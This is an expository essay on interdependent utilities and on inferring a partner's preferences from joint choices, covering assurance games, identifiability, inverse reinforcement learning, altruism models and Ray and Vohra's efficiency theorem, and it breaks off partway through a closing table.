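# Interdependent Utilities and Inferring a Partner's Preferences from Joint Choices

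## The problem of learning what a partner wants

Two agents have interdependent utilities when each one's well-being depends partly on how the other fares. Spouses are a familiar example. Often someone, usually one of the two, also tries to use the pair's joint choices to work out what the other wanted.

A couple eats at the same Thai restaurant every Friday. Perhaps both love Thai food. Perhaps one loves it and the other gives way, out of affection or because arguing is tiring. Or neither may like it much, and each goes because they think the other does. The couple's choices look the same in all three cases, so observing more Fridays would not show which is true.

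Economists, game theorists and machine learning researchers have worked on versions of this problem. It matters in AI because a software agent that acts for one person will repeatedly encounter people and other agents with different aims. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) lists understanding other agents, including their preferences, among the basic capabilities that cooperation requires.

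### A game in which ignorance costs both players

The basic tool is the utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent's choices maximise, or appear to maximise. In an ordinal utility function, only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article gives the example of an agent who ranks three bundles of goods. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. When the agent has to weigh risks, the gaps between the numbers also matter, and the function is cardinal.

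A payoff table lists these numbers for every combination of actions. Dafoe and colleagues use the table below for what they call a one-sided assurance game. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row plays D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The players, Row and Column, are two researchers who each choose a problem to work on. Column prefers problem C and would like Row to work on it too. Row is happy with either problem as long as they both work on the same one.

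A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. Row's best response is C if Column works on C (1 against 0) and D if Column works on D (1 against −0.1). Column's best response is C whatever Row does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which each agent's action is a best response to the others'. The only one here is (C, C), since at (D, D) Column would do better by switching to C. (C, C) is also the only Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Moving from (D, D) to (C, C) leaves Row's payoff unchanged and raises Column's by 1.

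So both players want the same outcome, and it is the only equilibrium. They can still miss it. Let p be the probability, in Row's eyes, that Column will choose C. Row's expected payoffs are:

- from C: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.1) = 1.1p − 0.1
- from D: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

C is the better choice for Row only if 2.1p is greater than 1.1, that is, if p is above about 0.52. If Row knows nothing about Column's preferences and sets p at 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so Row chooses D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1. Row reasoned correctly but didn't know that Column prefers C whatever Row does. Knowing that, Row would have set p to 1 and chosen C.

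Knowing a partner's payoffs is not always enough to coordinate with them. In the Stag Hunt, which Dafoe and colleagues discuss alongside the assurance game, each of two hunters gets 1 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting hare, and −1.2 for hunting stag alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Even a hunter who knows the other's payoffs perfectly should hunt hare unless the probability that the other will hunt stag is above about 0.55. To be that confident, the hunters need to talk or have some history together.

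Learning Column's preferences helps Row forecast Column's behaviour, even in situations that have not happened yet. Dafoe and colleagues accept that knowing a partner's full strategy would be enough, but a strategy covers every situation that could come up, so there is more to learn than with preferences. Nobody can observe most of a strategy, and the partner may have reasons to hide it.

### Serving someone and dealing with someone

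Much of the AI work on learning preferences concerns a machine that serves a person, gives that person's wishes priority, and tries to learn what they are. Dafoe and colleagues call this "vertical" coordination and contrast it with the "horizontal" kind, in which two or more parties all have preferences that count. When vertical coordination works, the machine and the person have purely common interests, so the person has every reason to help the machine learn their preferences. In designs called assistance games, the person may even learn to teach the machine better.

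Learning what anyone wants is hard, since people cannot fully state their preferences and may not have conscious access to all of them. With a partner, telling the truth may also be against the partner's interest. Column doesn't have this problem in the assurance game, where honestly saying "I prefer C" helps both players. It does arise in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, a driver gets 1.5 for going straight while the other swerves, 0.5 for swerving while the other goes straight, 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. A driver who can persuade the other that he would rather crash than swerve gets 1.5, because the other then swerves. This gives him a reason to lie, so his statements about his preferences are very weak evidence, and his past behaviour may also have been meant to mislead.

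Most dealings between separate parties lie between these examples. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an introductory course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts interactions into fully cooperative, fully competitive and mixed-motive ones, and puts nearly all human dealings in the mixed class. Pure conflict is also rare in simple formal games. Dafoe and colleagues find some common interest in the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games with two players, two actions each and strictly ranked outcomes. The Cooperative AI Foundation also points out that agents whose ultimate goals almost coincide can behave as if their motives were mixed when they lack information about each other. Row's retreat to D is close to this case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and in its terms Row's retreat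 is miscoordination caused by an information asymmetry.

### Two kinds of coupling

Row's payoff depends on what Column does. This strategic coupling makes the situation a game, a word the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves for cases in which at least one agent can do best only by anticipating how others will act. Strategic coupling requires no goodwill. In the encyclopedia's example, a fugitive chooses among three bridges while a hunter waits with a gun at one of them. The fugitive's fate depends on the hunter's choice, but the fugitive does not care about the hunter's welfare.

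Concern is a different kind of dependence, in which one agent's utility depends on how well the other fares, regardless of who or what caused it. A mother whose son has emigrated is happier when he is healthy, though nothing she does affects his health and nothing he does limits her choices. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both make one person's utility depend on another person.

The assurance game can show what concern adds. Call Row person 1 and Column person 2. Let v1 and v2 stand for private satisfaction, how good an outcome is for a person before any concern for others, and U1 and U2 for overall utility, which includes that concern. Suppose that the numbers in the table are private satisfactions, that Column cares only about Column (so U2 = v2), and that Row has a concern weight a, the amount that one unit of Column's utility adds to Row's own:

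U1 = v1 + a·U2

With a = 0.5, Row's overall utility becomes 1.5 at (C, C), −0.1 at (C, D), 0.25 at (D, C) and 1 at (D, D). Row should now play C whenever p is above 1.1/2.35, or about 0.47. At even odds the selfish Row goes for D and the caring Row for C. (If Column cared about Row as well, each utility would feed back into the other, and the sum would need more care.)

An observer cannot tell from a payoff table how much of a player's payoff comes from concern for the other player. On the reading of utility that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, a utility function represents whatever an agent's behaviour consistently promotes, so it already includes any concern for others. Row's original payoffs could belong to a selfish person, or to someone with a = 0.5 who does not much enjoy problem C but is glad to see Column do well. This second person's private satisfactions would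 be 0.5, −0.1, −0.25 and 1 in the same four cells, and adding half of Column's payoff in each cell gives the original numbers. Given the same beliefs about Column, the two versions of Row will always act the same way in this game.

The difference doesn't matter for strategic purposes, because Column only has to predict Row, and both versions of Row are equally predictable. But if Column cares about Row and wants to know whether Row is enjoying the work, Column needs to know which version of Row they are playing with.

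### What data can settle

Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data of that kind, as the two versions of Row do. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, defines a quantity as identified when no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. A quantity is partially identified if the data rule out some values but leave a set of others. Someone who watches Column choose C against every action of Row's learns that C is worth more to Column than D in each case, but not how much more. Equilibrium choices in games are likewise generally consistent with a set of different payoffs.

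Identification comes before statistics, because more data of the same kind can make an estimate more precise but cannot identify a quantity. If a quantity is not identified, the observer needs another kind of data or an extra assumption. Lewbel stresses that some assumptions are always present, even in a randomised experiment. For instance, researchers routinely assume that the people they treat do not influence the people they leave untreated.

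The textbook case already involves joint choice. In 1915, Lewbel recounts, the economist Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upward, was really a supply curve. Each recorded price and quantity was a deal that buyers and sellers had reached together. Because demand had shifted, the deals traced out the sellers' behaviour. Recording more deals would not have separated the two sides without a reason to think that only one of them had moved. A change in buyers' incomes can provide that reason if it shifts demand but not supply.

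### One agent choosing alone

Part of the difficulty of learning what a partner wants exists even when there is only one agent. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of estimating an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, and the agent's utility is the total it collects over time. In the basic form of the task, the agent is alone in an environment whose workings the observer fully understands. Even in this setting, Ng and Russell identified "degeneracy" as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal.

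Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result behind this. An agent's policy π, its rule for choosing an action in each state, is optimal for the reward list R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, P_a holds the corresponding probabilities for action a (a here labels an action, not the concern weight), I is the identity matrix, and γ is a discount on future rewards, between 0 and 1. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that sticks to π. Under the inequality, taking action a once instead of following π never leads, on average, to a state with higher long-run value.

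Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the left-hand side ten times larger but doesn't change its sign. Adding 5 to every reward has no effect, because the probabilities in each row of both matrices sum to one and the added terms cancel. So the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) fit the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh compare this to paying the agent in dollars or in cents. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, because all actions are then equally good for the agent.

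Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational and treat it as mostly superficial. They distinguish it from experimental ambiguity, which an observer can reduce. Suppose someone picks curry from a menu of curry, soup and salad. Their utilities for the three dishes could be 3, 2 and 1, in that order, or 3, 1 and 2. Their next choice, with curry off the menu, would show which is right. Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can design environments freely, a small number of experiments recovers any non-constant reward function up to its units. More data from one fixed environment would not be enough, because the reward stays unidentified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

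All of this assumes that the agent plans perfectly. People do not, and their mistakes are often systematic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns rewards into behaviour with whatever biases it has. The observer sees only the behaviour. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Observing the agent in different environments does not necessarily help, because the planner may be flawed in all of them. Whatever a helper then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that remains possible.

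The natural reply is that such planners are absurd and that a sensible observer would prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not rescue the inference. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Among the simplest explanations of any behaviour are three degenerate ones:

- the agent wants nothing and just behaves this way
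- the agent gets a reward for each thing it happens to do, and takes it
- the agent hates each thing it does, and always picks what it hates most

Any reasonable explanation of a person's choices can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in a way that works against those wants. The reversed explanation fits the same choices and is about as simple as the original. Column, who always works on C, may love C, or may hate it and consistently fail to avoid it.

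This argument is not conclusive. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the result fails in a contrived language. They also conjecture, rather than prove, that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, citing evidence that human biases are intricate. They observe that people judge one another's wants and errors all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. Two people from one culture may share many of them, but it is less clear that a person and a machine do, or two machines from different developers.

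In practice, every observer assumes a planner, usually some form of noisy optimality, in which good actions are more likely than bad ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every such model will be wrong to some degree, except possibly in very narrow domains. For example, most models assume the agent is neutral about risk, and people often are not. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models to smaller ones. They add that how much a wrong model matters depends on the observer's purpose, since a false reward function that produces the right behaviour is enough for imitating the agent but not for learning its motives.

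Rescaling an agent's utility is harmless when the agent is considered alone, but it matters once somebody else cares about that agent. In the earlier example, Row has a concern weight of 0.5 and plays C when p is above 0.47. If we multiply all of Column's payoffs by 10, Column's behaviour does not change. But if Row applies the same weight to the new payoffs, the threshold drops to 0.24, and Row will now join Column even when p is only 0.25. To keep Row's behaviour the same, the weight would have to shrink to 0.05. A concern weight therefore has no meaning until someone fixes the size of a unit of Column's utility, and Column's own choices fit every size equally well.

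## Utilities that depend on each other

So far only Row has cared about Column. If each cares about the other, each utility becomes an input to the other, and it isn't obvious that any two numbers will fit. Suppose that person 1 and person 2 have settled on a unit for each utility. Then both of these equations have to hold at once:

U1 = v1 + a·U2

U2 = v2 + b·U1

To break the circle, replace U2 in the equation for U1 with v2 + b·U1:

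U1 = v1 + a·(v2 + b·U1) = v1 + a·v2 + ab·U1

Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − ab)·U1 = v1 + a·v2. Dividing by 1 − ab gives person 1's overall utility, and the same steps give person 2's:

U1 = (v1 + a·v2)/(1 − ab)

U2 = (v2 + b·v1)/(1 − ab)

If a dinner gives person 1 a private satisfaction of 2 and person 2 a private satisfaction of 1, and both concern weights are 0.5, then 1 − ab is 0.75. U1 is therefore 2.5/0.75, or about 3.33, and U2 is 2/0.75, or about 2.67. The two utilities are consistent, since 2 plus half of 2.67 is about 3.33.

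*Taking into account another's preferences*, a LessWrong forum thread, derives the same formula by adding up the effects of each person's happiness on the other. Person 1 enjoys the dinner, person 2 is glad of that, person 1 is glad that person 2 is glad, and so on. Each round trip multiplies the effect by ab, so U1 is (v1 + a·v2) times the sum 1 + ab + (ab)² + … When ab is 0.25, the terms shrink quickly and the sum is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. If the weights are positive and ab is 1 or more, the terms don't shrink and the sum is infinite.

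Person 1's best choice does not depend on b, which puzzled the person who opened the thread, who had expected that it would. The weight b affects U1 only through the factor 1/(1 − ab), which multiplies the utility of every outcome equally and so does not change their ranking. If Column now cares about Row with b = 0.5, all of Row's payoffs in the assurance game grow by a third, and Row still plays C only if p is above 0.47.

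### When the feedback runs away

Unlike a and b, the product ab doesn't depend on units. If we multiply U2 by 10, a shrinks to a tenth, b grows tenfold and ab stays the same. So a concern weight of 2 is harmless as long as the partner's weight is below 0.5.

*Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) describes three ways a pair of interdependent utilities can go wrong. In an example from the economist David Pearce, each person's utility equals 1 plus the other's. No two numbers satisfy both conditions, because each would have to be larger than the other. This is the linear system with both weights and both private satisfactions equal to 1, so 1 − ab is zero.

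Feedback between utilities can also allow more than one solution. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be 0 or both can be 1. Ray and Vohra, who take this example from Vásquez and Weretka, interpret it as two people in love who could both be happy or both be unhappy. Nothing else in their lives has to differ between the two cases, so someone who knew both utility functions and everything the couple did still would not know how they felt.

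The strangest case has exactly one solution. Let x1 and x2 be the amounts of some good that the two people have, and let both concern weights be 2:

U1 = x1 + 2·U2

U2 = x2 + 2·U1

Here ab is 4, and the formula gives U1 = −(x1 + 2·x2)/3. Both people like the good and like each other, yet more of it for either of them lowers both utilities. Pearce objected that no plausible process of adjustment leads to such a solution. If person 1 loses one unit of the good, U1 falls by 1, which lowers U2 by 2, which lowers U1 by a further 4, and so on without end. But the formula gives an increase in U1 of 1/3.

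Ted Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) poses a puzzle about such a couple. Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other. Each wears a hedonimeter, or happiness gauge, on the abdomen, and their clothing is flimsy enough that each can see how happy the other is. If both weights were 2, the equations imply that they should throw the spaghetti away. The sensible conclusion is that no couple has those weights. The gauges show U and not v, so to find out how much Juliet enjoyed her own plate, Romeo would have to subtract b times his own reading from hers.

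Dislike makes a concern weight negative. When two people dislike each other, ab is positive and has to stay below 1, as it does when they love each other. When one loves and the other hates, ab is negative and the formula always gives a single answer, but that answer may not be stable. For example, if a is 2, b is −1 and person 1 overestimates U2 by 0.1, then U1 is too high by 0.2, which makes U2 too low by 0.2, which makes U1 too low by 0.4, and the errors keep growing. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, therefore distinguish ab < 1 from the stricter requirement that −1 < ab < 1.

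In larger groups, checking each pair isn't enough. Suppose three people each put a weight of 0.6 on each of the other two. Any two of them alone would be fine, because the product of their weights is 0.36. But if each has a private satisfaction of 1, all three utilities must satisfy U = 1 + 1.2·U, which gives U = −5. Pearce used a condition on the whole table of weights that every subgroup must pass. Economists know it from input-output models as the Hawkins–Simon condition. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied well-behaved systems using dominant-diagonal matrices. In such a system, one can choose units so that a one-unit rise in everybody else's utility moves a person's own utility by less than one unit.

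### What exactly one cares about

Romeo may want Juliet to eat vegetables whether or not she likes them, which economists call paternalistic altruism. Or he may care how much she enjoys her own plate (v2), or how happy she is overall (U2), including her pleasure in seeing him eat. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) calls concern for v2 specific altruism and concern for U2 general altruism. Both are nonpaternalistic because they depend on Juliet's preferences rather than Romeo's ideas about her diet.

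For two people with fixed weights, the two nonpaternalistic kinds lead to the same choices, because Romeo ranks outcomes by v1 + a·v2 either way. One participant in the LessWrong thread concluded that the models were equivalent, and that the version with private satisfaction was more flexible because its weights have no upper limit. With that version, two people who each care twice as much about the other's enjoyment as about their own will keep offering each other the last forkful, but their utilities stay finite.

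Another participant answered that the echo is real, because happiness is better when someone shares it. An evening with v1 = 1 and v2 = 0 is worth 1 to a person spending it alone, and 1.33 with a partner when both weights are 0.5. Both participants have a point, because the echo affects the comparison between options only when b differs between them, for instance when someone is choosing whom to live with.

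The difference also matters when a third person is involved. If Romeo puts a weight of 0.5 on Juliet's overall utility and she puts 0.4 on her nurse's, Romeo indirectly puts 0.2 on the nurse. If he cared only about Juliet's private satisfaction, he would put no weight on the nurse's happiness. Simon and colleagues point out that, with general altruism, one person's well-being can affect another's even if the two never interact directly.

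Bell and Keeney (2009), in *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, wanted people who decide together to keep their personal preferences separate from their altruistic ones. In their example, Joan and Dan are choosing among a Brazilian, a French and a Thai restaurant. Each wants to please the other and guesses that the other likes French food best. Joan suggests the French restaurant and Dan agrees, but over dinner they discover that both would have preferred the Thai one. Neither person's own preference had entered the decision, because each had relied on a guess about the other's.

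Bell and Keeney also argued that an altruistic utility function should count only the partner's private satisfaction, because using overall utility leads to double counting. If Dan enjoys his meal, his enjoyment counts once as his own and again because it pleases Joan, whose pleasure pleases Dan, and so on without end.

Simon and colleagues answer that nobody has to go through the endless sequence. One can solve for the utilities that fit together, much as one solves for a Nash equilibrium without tracing every response to a response. They use weights that sum to one. If each person gives half the weight to their own satisfaction and half to the partner's overall utility, then

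U1 = ½·v1 + ½·U2 = ½·v1 + ¼·v2 + ¼·U1,

and so U1 = ⅔·v1 + ⅓·v2. Half the weight on the partner's overall utility turns into a third on the partner's private satisfaction.

For curved functions, Simon and colleagues rely on the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions for solving a set of equations for some of the variables near a known solution. The method works if the sensitivity of U1 to U2 multiplied by the sensitivity of U2 to U1 is not exactly 1. In the linear case, this product is ab. The product must be below 1 to rule out perverse solutions as well. They expect it to be below 1 in practice, because decision analysts normally ask people for weights that sum to one. The exception in their linear model is a couple in which neither person gives any weight to their own satisfaction. The equations then reduce to U1 = U2 and do not determine the level of either utility. The LessWrong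 thread has a familiar version, in which each person only wants to do whatever the other wants.

This deals with the infinite regress, but it doesn't settle the fairness question of whether Dan's enjoyment should count twice when somebody adds up the two utilities.

It also matters in practice whether a person gives weight to their partner's overall utility or to their partner's private satisfaction. Suppose that both members of a couple give equal weight to their own enjoyment and the other's overall utility. The Thai restaurant gives private satisfactions of 3 and 1, and the French one gives 1.5 and 3. Person 1's overall utility is then 2.33 for Thai and 2 for French. An adviser who applies the equal weights to private satisfactions instead gets 2 for Thai and 2.25 for French, and wrongly chooses French for person 1. Person 2 does prefer French, by 2.5 to 1.67, so the two disagree despite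 their mutual concern. Simon and colleagues show that in the linear model, two people who differ in their private satisfactions will never have identical overall utilities, however much they care about each other.

### Why a well-behaved system has efficient equilibria

Now let each person control an action, x1 or x2, and let their utilities take the form

U1 = f1(x1, U2)

U2 = f2(x2, U1)

Person 2's action can then affect person 1 only by making person 2 more or less happy. Ray and Vohra call such a system coherent if, for every pair of actions, it has exactly one solution and sufficiently large utilities, positive or negative, shrink in magnitude when fed back into the functions. They also require continuity, so that a tiny change in one person's utility never makes the other's jump. With three or more people, each subgroup must also be coherent when the utilities of everyone outside it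 stay fixed.

Ray and Vohra prove that every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal under these conditions. The result holds whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of each.

The linear case shows why. Here v1 depends only on x1, and v2 only on x2. U1 rises with v1 whatever person 2 does, so person 1 maximises v1, and person 2 likewise maximises v2. If they like each other, no other outcome could be better for either. If they dislike each other, with both weights at −0.5, they still can't both gain from a pact to enjoy themselves less. Person 1 would gain only if person 2 gave up more than twice as much satisfaction as person 1 did, and person 2 would gain only if person 1 gave up more than twice as much as person 2 did.

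With stronger hatred, the equilibrium can be bad for both people, and a pact to enjoy themselves more would help them. In an example from Ray and Vohra, two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy, can each enjoy up to one unit of whiskey, and each puts a weight of −2 on the other's utility. Solving the equations gives U1 = (2·x2 − x1)/3. In the only equilibrium, both men abstain and get a utility of 0, although each would get ⅓ if both drank their full unit. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, because ab is 4 and the feedback doesn't die out.

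The proof for curved functions goes by contradiction. Let (x1, x2) be an equilibrium with utilities (u1, u2). Suppose that some other pair of actions (y1, y2) gives utilities (w1, w2) that are better for at least one person and worse for neither. Ray and Vohra first show that changing one's action pays exactly when it would pay if the partner's utility stood still. Feedback can enlarge or shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a loss. Since nobody gains by changing action at an equilibrium,

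f1(y1, u2) ≤ u1 and f2(y2, u1) ≤ u2.

By assumption, the utilities (w1, w2) fit the actions (y1, y2). If the two people like each other, we can find a second solution for the same actions by starting from (u1, u2) and repeatedly applying f1 and f2. The two inequalities mean that neither utility rises at the first step, and with goodwill lower inputs never give higher outputs, so neither rises at any later step. Because of damping, the utilities settle at a pair no higher than (u1, u2). This pair also fits (y1, y2), and it is different from (w1, w2). But a coherent system has only one solution for each pair of actions, so the better outcome cannot exist.

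When feelings are negative or mixed, Ray and Vohra draw the two functions as curves on a graph of U1 against U2. The curves cross at (w1, w2), and the inequalities and the damping force them to cross again. This graph works only for two players. For more than two, the proof removes players from the game until one is left.

Heifetz and colleagues reach the same conclusion for smooth utilities under a somewhat different condition. In the two-person linear case, this condition becomes ab < 1, which allows one of the two weights to exceed 1. Ray and Vohra's damping condition excludes such a weight when applied to utilities in the units given.

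### The prisoner's dilemma and real cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would rather cooperate together than defect together. Ray and Vohra use these payoffs:

| | Person 2 cooperates | Person 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Person 1 defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium and is not Pareto optimal, so the theorem cannot apply. One can still rewrite the game so that each player's payoff depends on their own action and their partner's payoff, because one can tell from a player's payoff what that player did. A cooperator gets 3 when the partner gets 3, and 1 when the partner gets 4. A defector gets 4 when the partner gets 1, and 2 when the partner gets 2. Ray and Vohra prove that a very broad class of games can be rewritten in this way.

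The table can't satisfy all the conditions. It leaves open what a cooperator would get if the partner had 2, but this can't be more than 2, or else, in a coherent and continuous system, a player would gain by abandoning mutual defection. When the partner's utility is very low, damping puts the cooperator's utility above it. If there are no jumps, the two utilities must therefore be equal at some level e, no higher than 2. Mutual cooperation then has two solutions, (e, e) and (3, 3), so the system is not coherent.

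Allowing jumps in the utility functions restores the single solution. In Ray and Vohra's version, a defector's utility is 6 minus twice the partner's when the partner's is at most 3, and 3 when it is higher. So as the partner's utility rises above 3, the defector's jumps from 0 to 3, and it is hard to think of a feeling that works like this. The game is hard to describe with interdependent utilities because a prisoner suffers from the partner's confession, not from the partner's happiness.

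Ray and Vohra do not claim that equilibria are usually efficient, or that situations like the ones they study are common. In most dealings, a partner's action affects a person directly as well as through the person's concern for the partner. If the payoffs in the table are private satisfactions, Person 1 prefers to cooperate only if a is above 0.5, so two people with weights of 0.3 will both defect even though they care about each other. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook chapter, notes that people often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and offers altruism as one possible explanation. If altruism is the reason, it works by making cooperation the better choice for each player, not through Ray and Vohra's theorem.

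Concern can even create a bad equilibrium. In the assurance game, the selfish Column always chose problem C, and (C, C) was the only equilibrium. With concern weights of 0.5 for Row and 0.6 for Column, ab is only 0.3, but (D, D) becomes an equilibrium too. If Row works on D, Column now prefers to join Row despite disliking D, because joining gives Column 0.86 and working on C alone gives 0.71. Both are worse off at (D, D), where Row gets 1.43 and Column gets 0.86, than at (C, C), where they get 2.14 and 2.29.

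The theorem can also fail when supply is limited, since what one person takes the other cannot have. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, Romeo and Juliet each start with a portion of spaghetti, which they can trade for money in a market. Private satisfaction from spaghetti is the square root of the amount eaten, Romeo's concern weight is 2 and Juliet's is ¼. In the market equilibrium each eats one portion, and leaving money aside, their utilities are 6 and 2.5. If Romeo gave Juliet about 0.7 of his portion, their utilities would rise to about 6.3 and 2.9. Romeo would be happier giving the food away, but in this market he chooses only how much he eats himself.

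Where the theorem does apply, a person may need to know little about their partner. In the linear case, as Heifetz and colleagues note, each person's equilibrium action is best whatever the other does. Romeo only has to maximise v1, which he can do without knowing what Juliet likes or how she feels about him. Joan and Dan can't do this, because they are choosing one restaurant for both of them and that choice determines both v1 and v2. They can still end up eating French food, however moderate their affection.

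## What individual and joint choices reveal about concern

The simplest evidence of concern is a choice that one person makes alone but that affects both people. If Joan had picked the restaurant by herself, knowing what Dan likes, her choice would have shown how much of her own pleasure she was willing to give up for his.

As long as ab is below 1, person 1 ranks outcomes by v1 + a·v2 whether they care about their partner's private satisfaction or their partner's overall utility. So we can't tell which one they care about from their solo choices, no matter how many we observe.

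Solo choices can still be evidence of paternalism. For instance, Romeo might serve Juliet vegetables even though he knows she prefers spaghetti, which would cost him nothing extra. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, reserve "caring" for concern that respects the other person's own ranking.

The size of the concern is harder to establish. Suppose that two people with equal incomes each get the chance to give up money so that the other gains. Person 1 will give up £1 if person 2 gains at least £2. Person 2 will give up £1 only if person 1 gains at least £4. Let s be the private satisfaction that person 2 gets from an extra pound, divided by what person 1 gets from one. Then:

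a·s = 1/2

b/s = 1/4

If a pound means the same to both, s is 1, a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, so person 1 cares more. If a pound means twice as much to person 2, s is 2, a is 0.25 and b is 0.5, so person 2 cares more. Multiplying the two equations removes s and gives ab = 1/8. So without a way to compare the units of v1 and v2, only the product ab is identified. This product determines how strongly the two utilities feed back into each other, but not which partner cares more.

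### Concern for a third person

Romeo may care about Juliet's nurse directly, or only because Juliet does. Suppose an observer watches him divide gifts among himself, Juliet and the nurse, and infers that Romeo counts a unit of Juliet's private satisfaction as 0.5 of a unit of his own, and a unit of the nurse's as 0.2. When Juliet divides gifts, she counts a unit of the nurse's satisfaction as 0.4 of a unit of her own. For simplicity, assume that neither woman cares about Romeo and that the nurse doesn't care about Juliet.

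If Romeo cares about other people's overall utilities, his concern for Juliet already accounts for the nurse's 0.2, so none of it is direct concern for the nurse. If he cares about their private satisfactions instead, the whole 0.2 is direct concern.

Everyone's separate choices reveal who cares directly about whom if the observer can assume that all three care about overall utilities. Let A be the table of direct concern weights, with zeros on the diagonal because nobody has a direct weight on their own utility. Then U = v + A·U, so U = (I − A)⁻¹v. Each person's choices determine one row of (I − A)⁻¹, up to a multiple. The observer can invert the resulting table, use the zeros on A's diagonal to fix the multiples, and read off A. A change of units would alter the sizes of the direct weights, but any zeros would stay zero.

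Without that assumption, the same choices also fit three people who care only about private satisfactions. Ruling out ill will can help narrow the possible explanations. If Romeo's gifts had put no weight on the nurse, he would either care only about Juliet's private satisfaction or dislike the nurse enough to cancel the weight she would get through his concern for Juliet.

Observing how preferences respond to a change can also help. Suppose Juliet and the nurse quarrel, and Juliet's weight on the nurse drops from 0.4 to zero. Romeo's weight on the nurse also drops to zero if it came through Juliet, but stays at 0.2 if it was direct. Dziewulski and Wozny's (2026) model of altruism suits this kind of evidence because it represents a person by a function that takes the preferences of whoever the person is dealing with and returns the person's own.

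Bergstrom studied the general question in his 1999 paper. He asked when a system of interdependent utilities gives each person a unique utility function over allocations (lists of who gets what). He also identified the class of transformations that turn one such system into another with the same preferences over allocations. A simple transformation of this kind puts the utilities on a new scale and adjusts everyone's concern to match. In the two-person case, multiply both utilities by 1 − ab and call the results W1 and W2. The equation for person 1 becomes

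W1 = (1 − ab)·v1 + a·W2,

and its solution is W1 = v1 + a·v2. That is exactly the utility of someone who cares only about the partner's private satisfaction. So for two people, the two kinds of concern are the same preferences on different scales.

Bergstrom's theory also covers infinitely many generations, including a model of Kimball's in which each generation cares about both its parents and its children. If each generation puts a direct weight of 0.4 on its parents' overall utility and 0.4 on its children's, then solving the system gives its children's private satisfaction 0.5 times the weight of its own, its grandchildren's 0.25 times and its great-grandchildren's 0.125 times. A grandmother in this model leaves money to her grandchildren even though she has no direct concern for them.

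### Ten units split 6 to 4

Couples make many choices together. Suppose that they choose the outcome with the highest value of

λU1 + (1 − λ)U2,

where λ is person 1's bargaining weight. Putting in the solutions for U1 and U2 gives

[λ(v1 + a·v2) + (1 − λ)(v2 + b·v1)]/(1 − ab).

Collecting the terms in v1 and v2 gives a weight of λ + (1 − λ)b on v1 and a weight of λa + 1 − λ on v2, both divided by 1 − ab. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the choice:

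r = (λ + (1 − λ)b)/(λa + 1 − λ)

The ratio depends on three unknowns, and the couple's joint choices determine only the ratio.

Suppose that a couple regularly has ten units of something to divide and always gives 6 to person 1 and 4 to person 2. Let each person's private satisfaction be the logarithm of their own amount. The couple then maximises r·ln(x1) + ln(x2), which gives person 1 a share of r/(1 + r). A share of 0.6 means that r is 1.5. At least three quite different couples would do this:

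| | λ | a | b | Joint split | Person 1 divides alone | Person 2 divides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish partners | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 6 to 4 | 10 to 0 | 0 to 10 |
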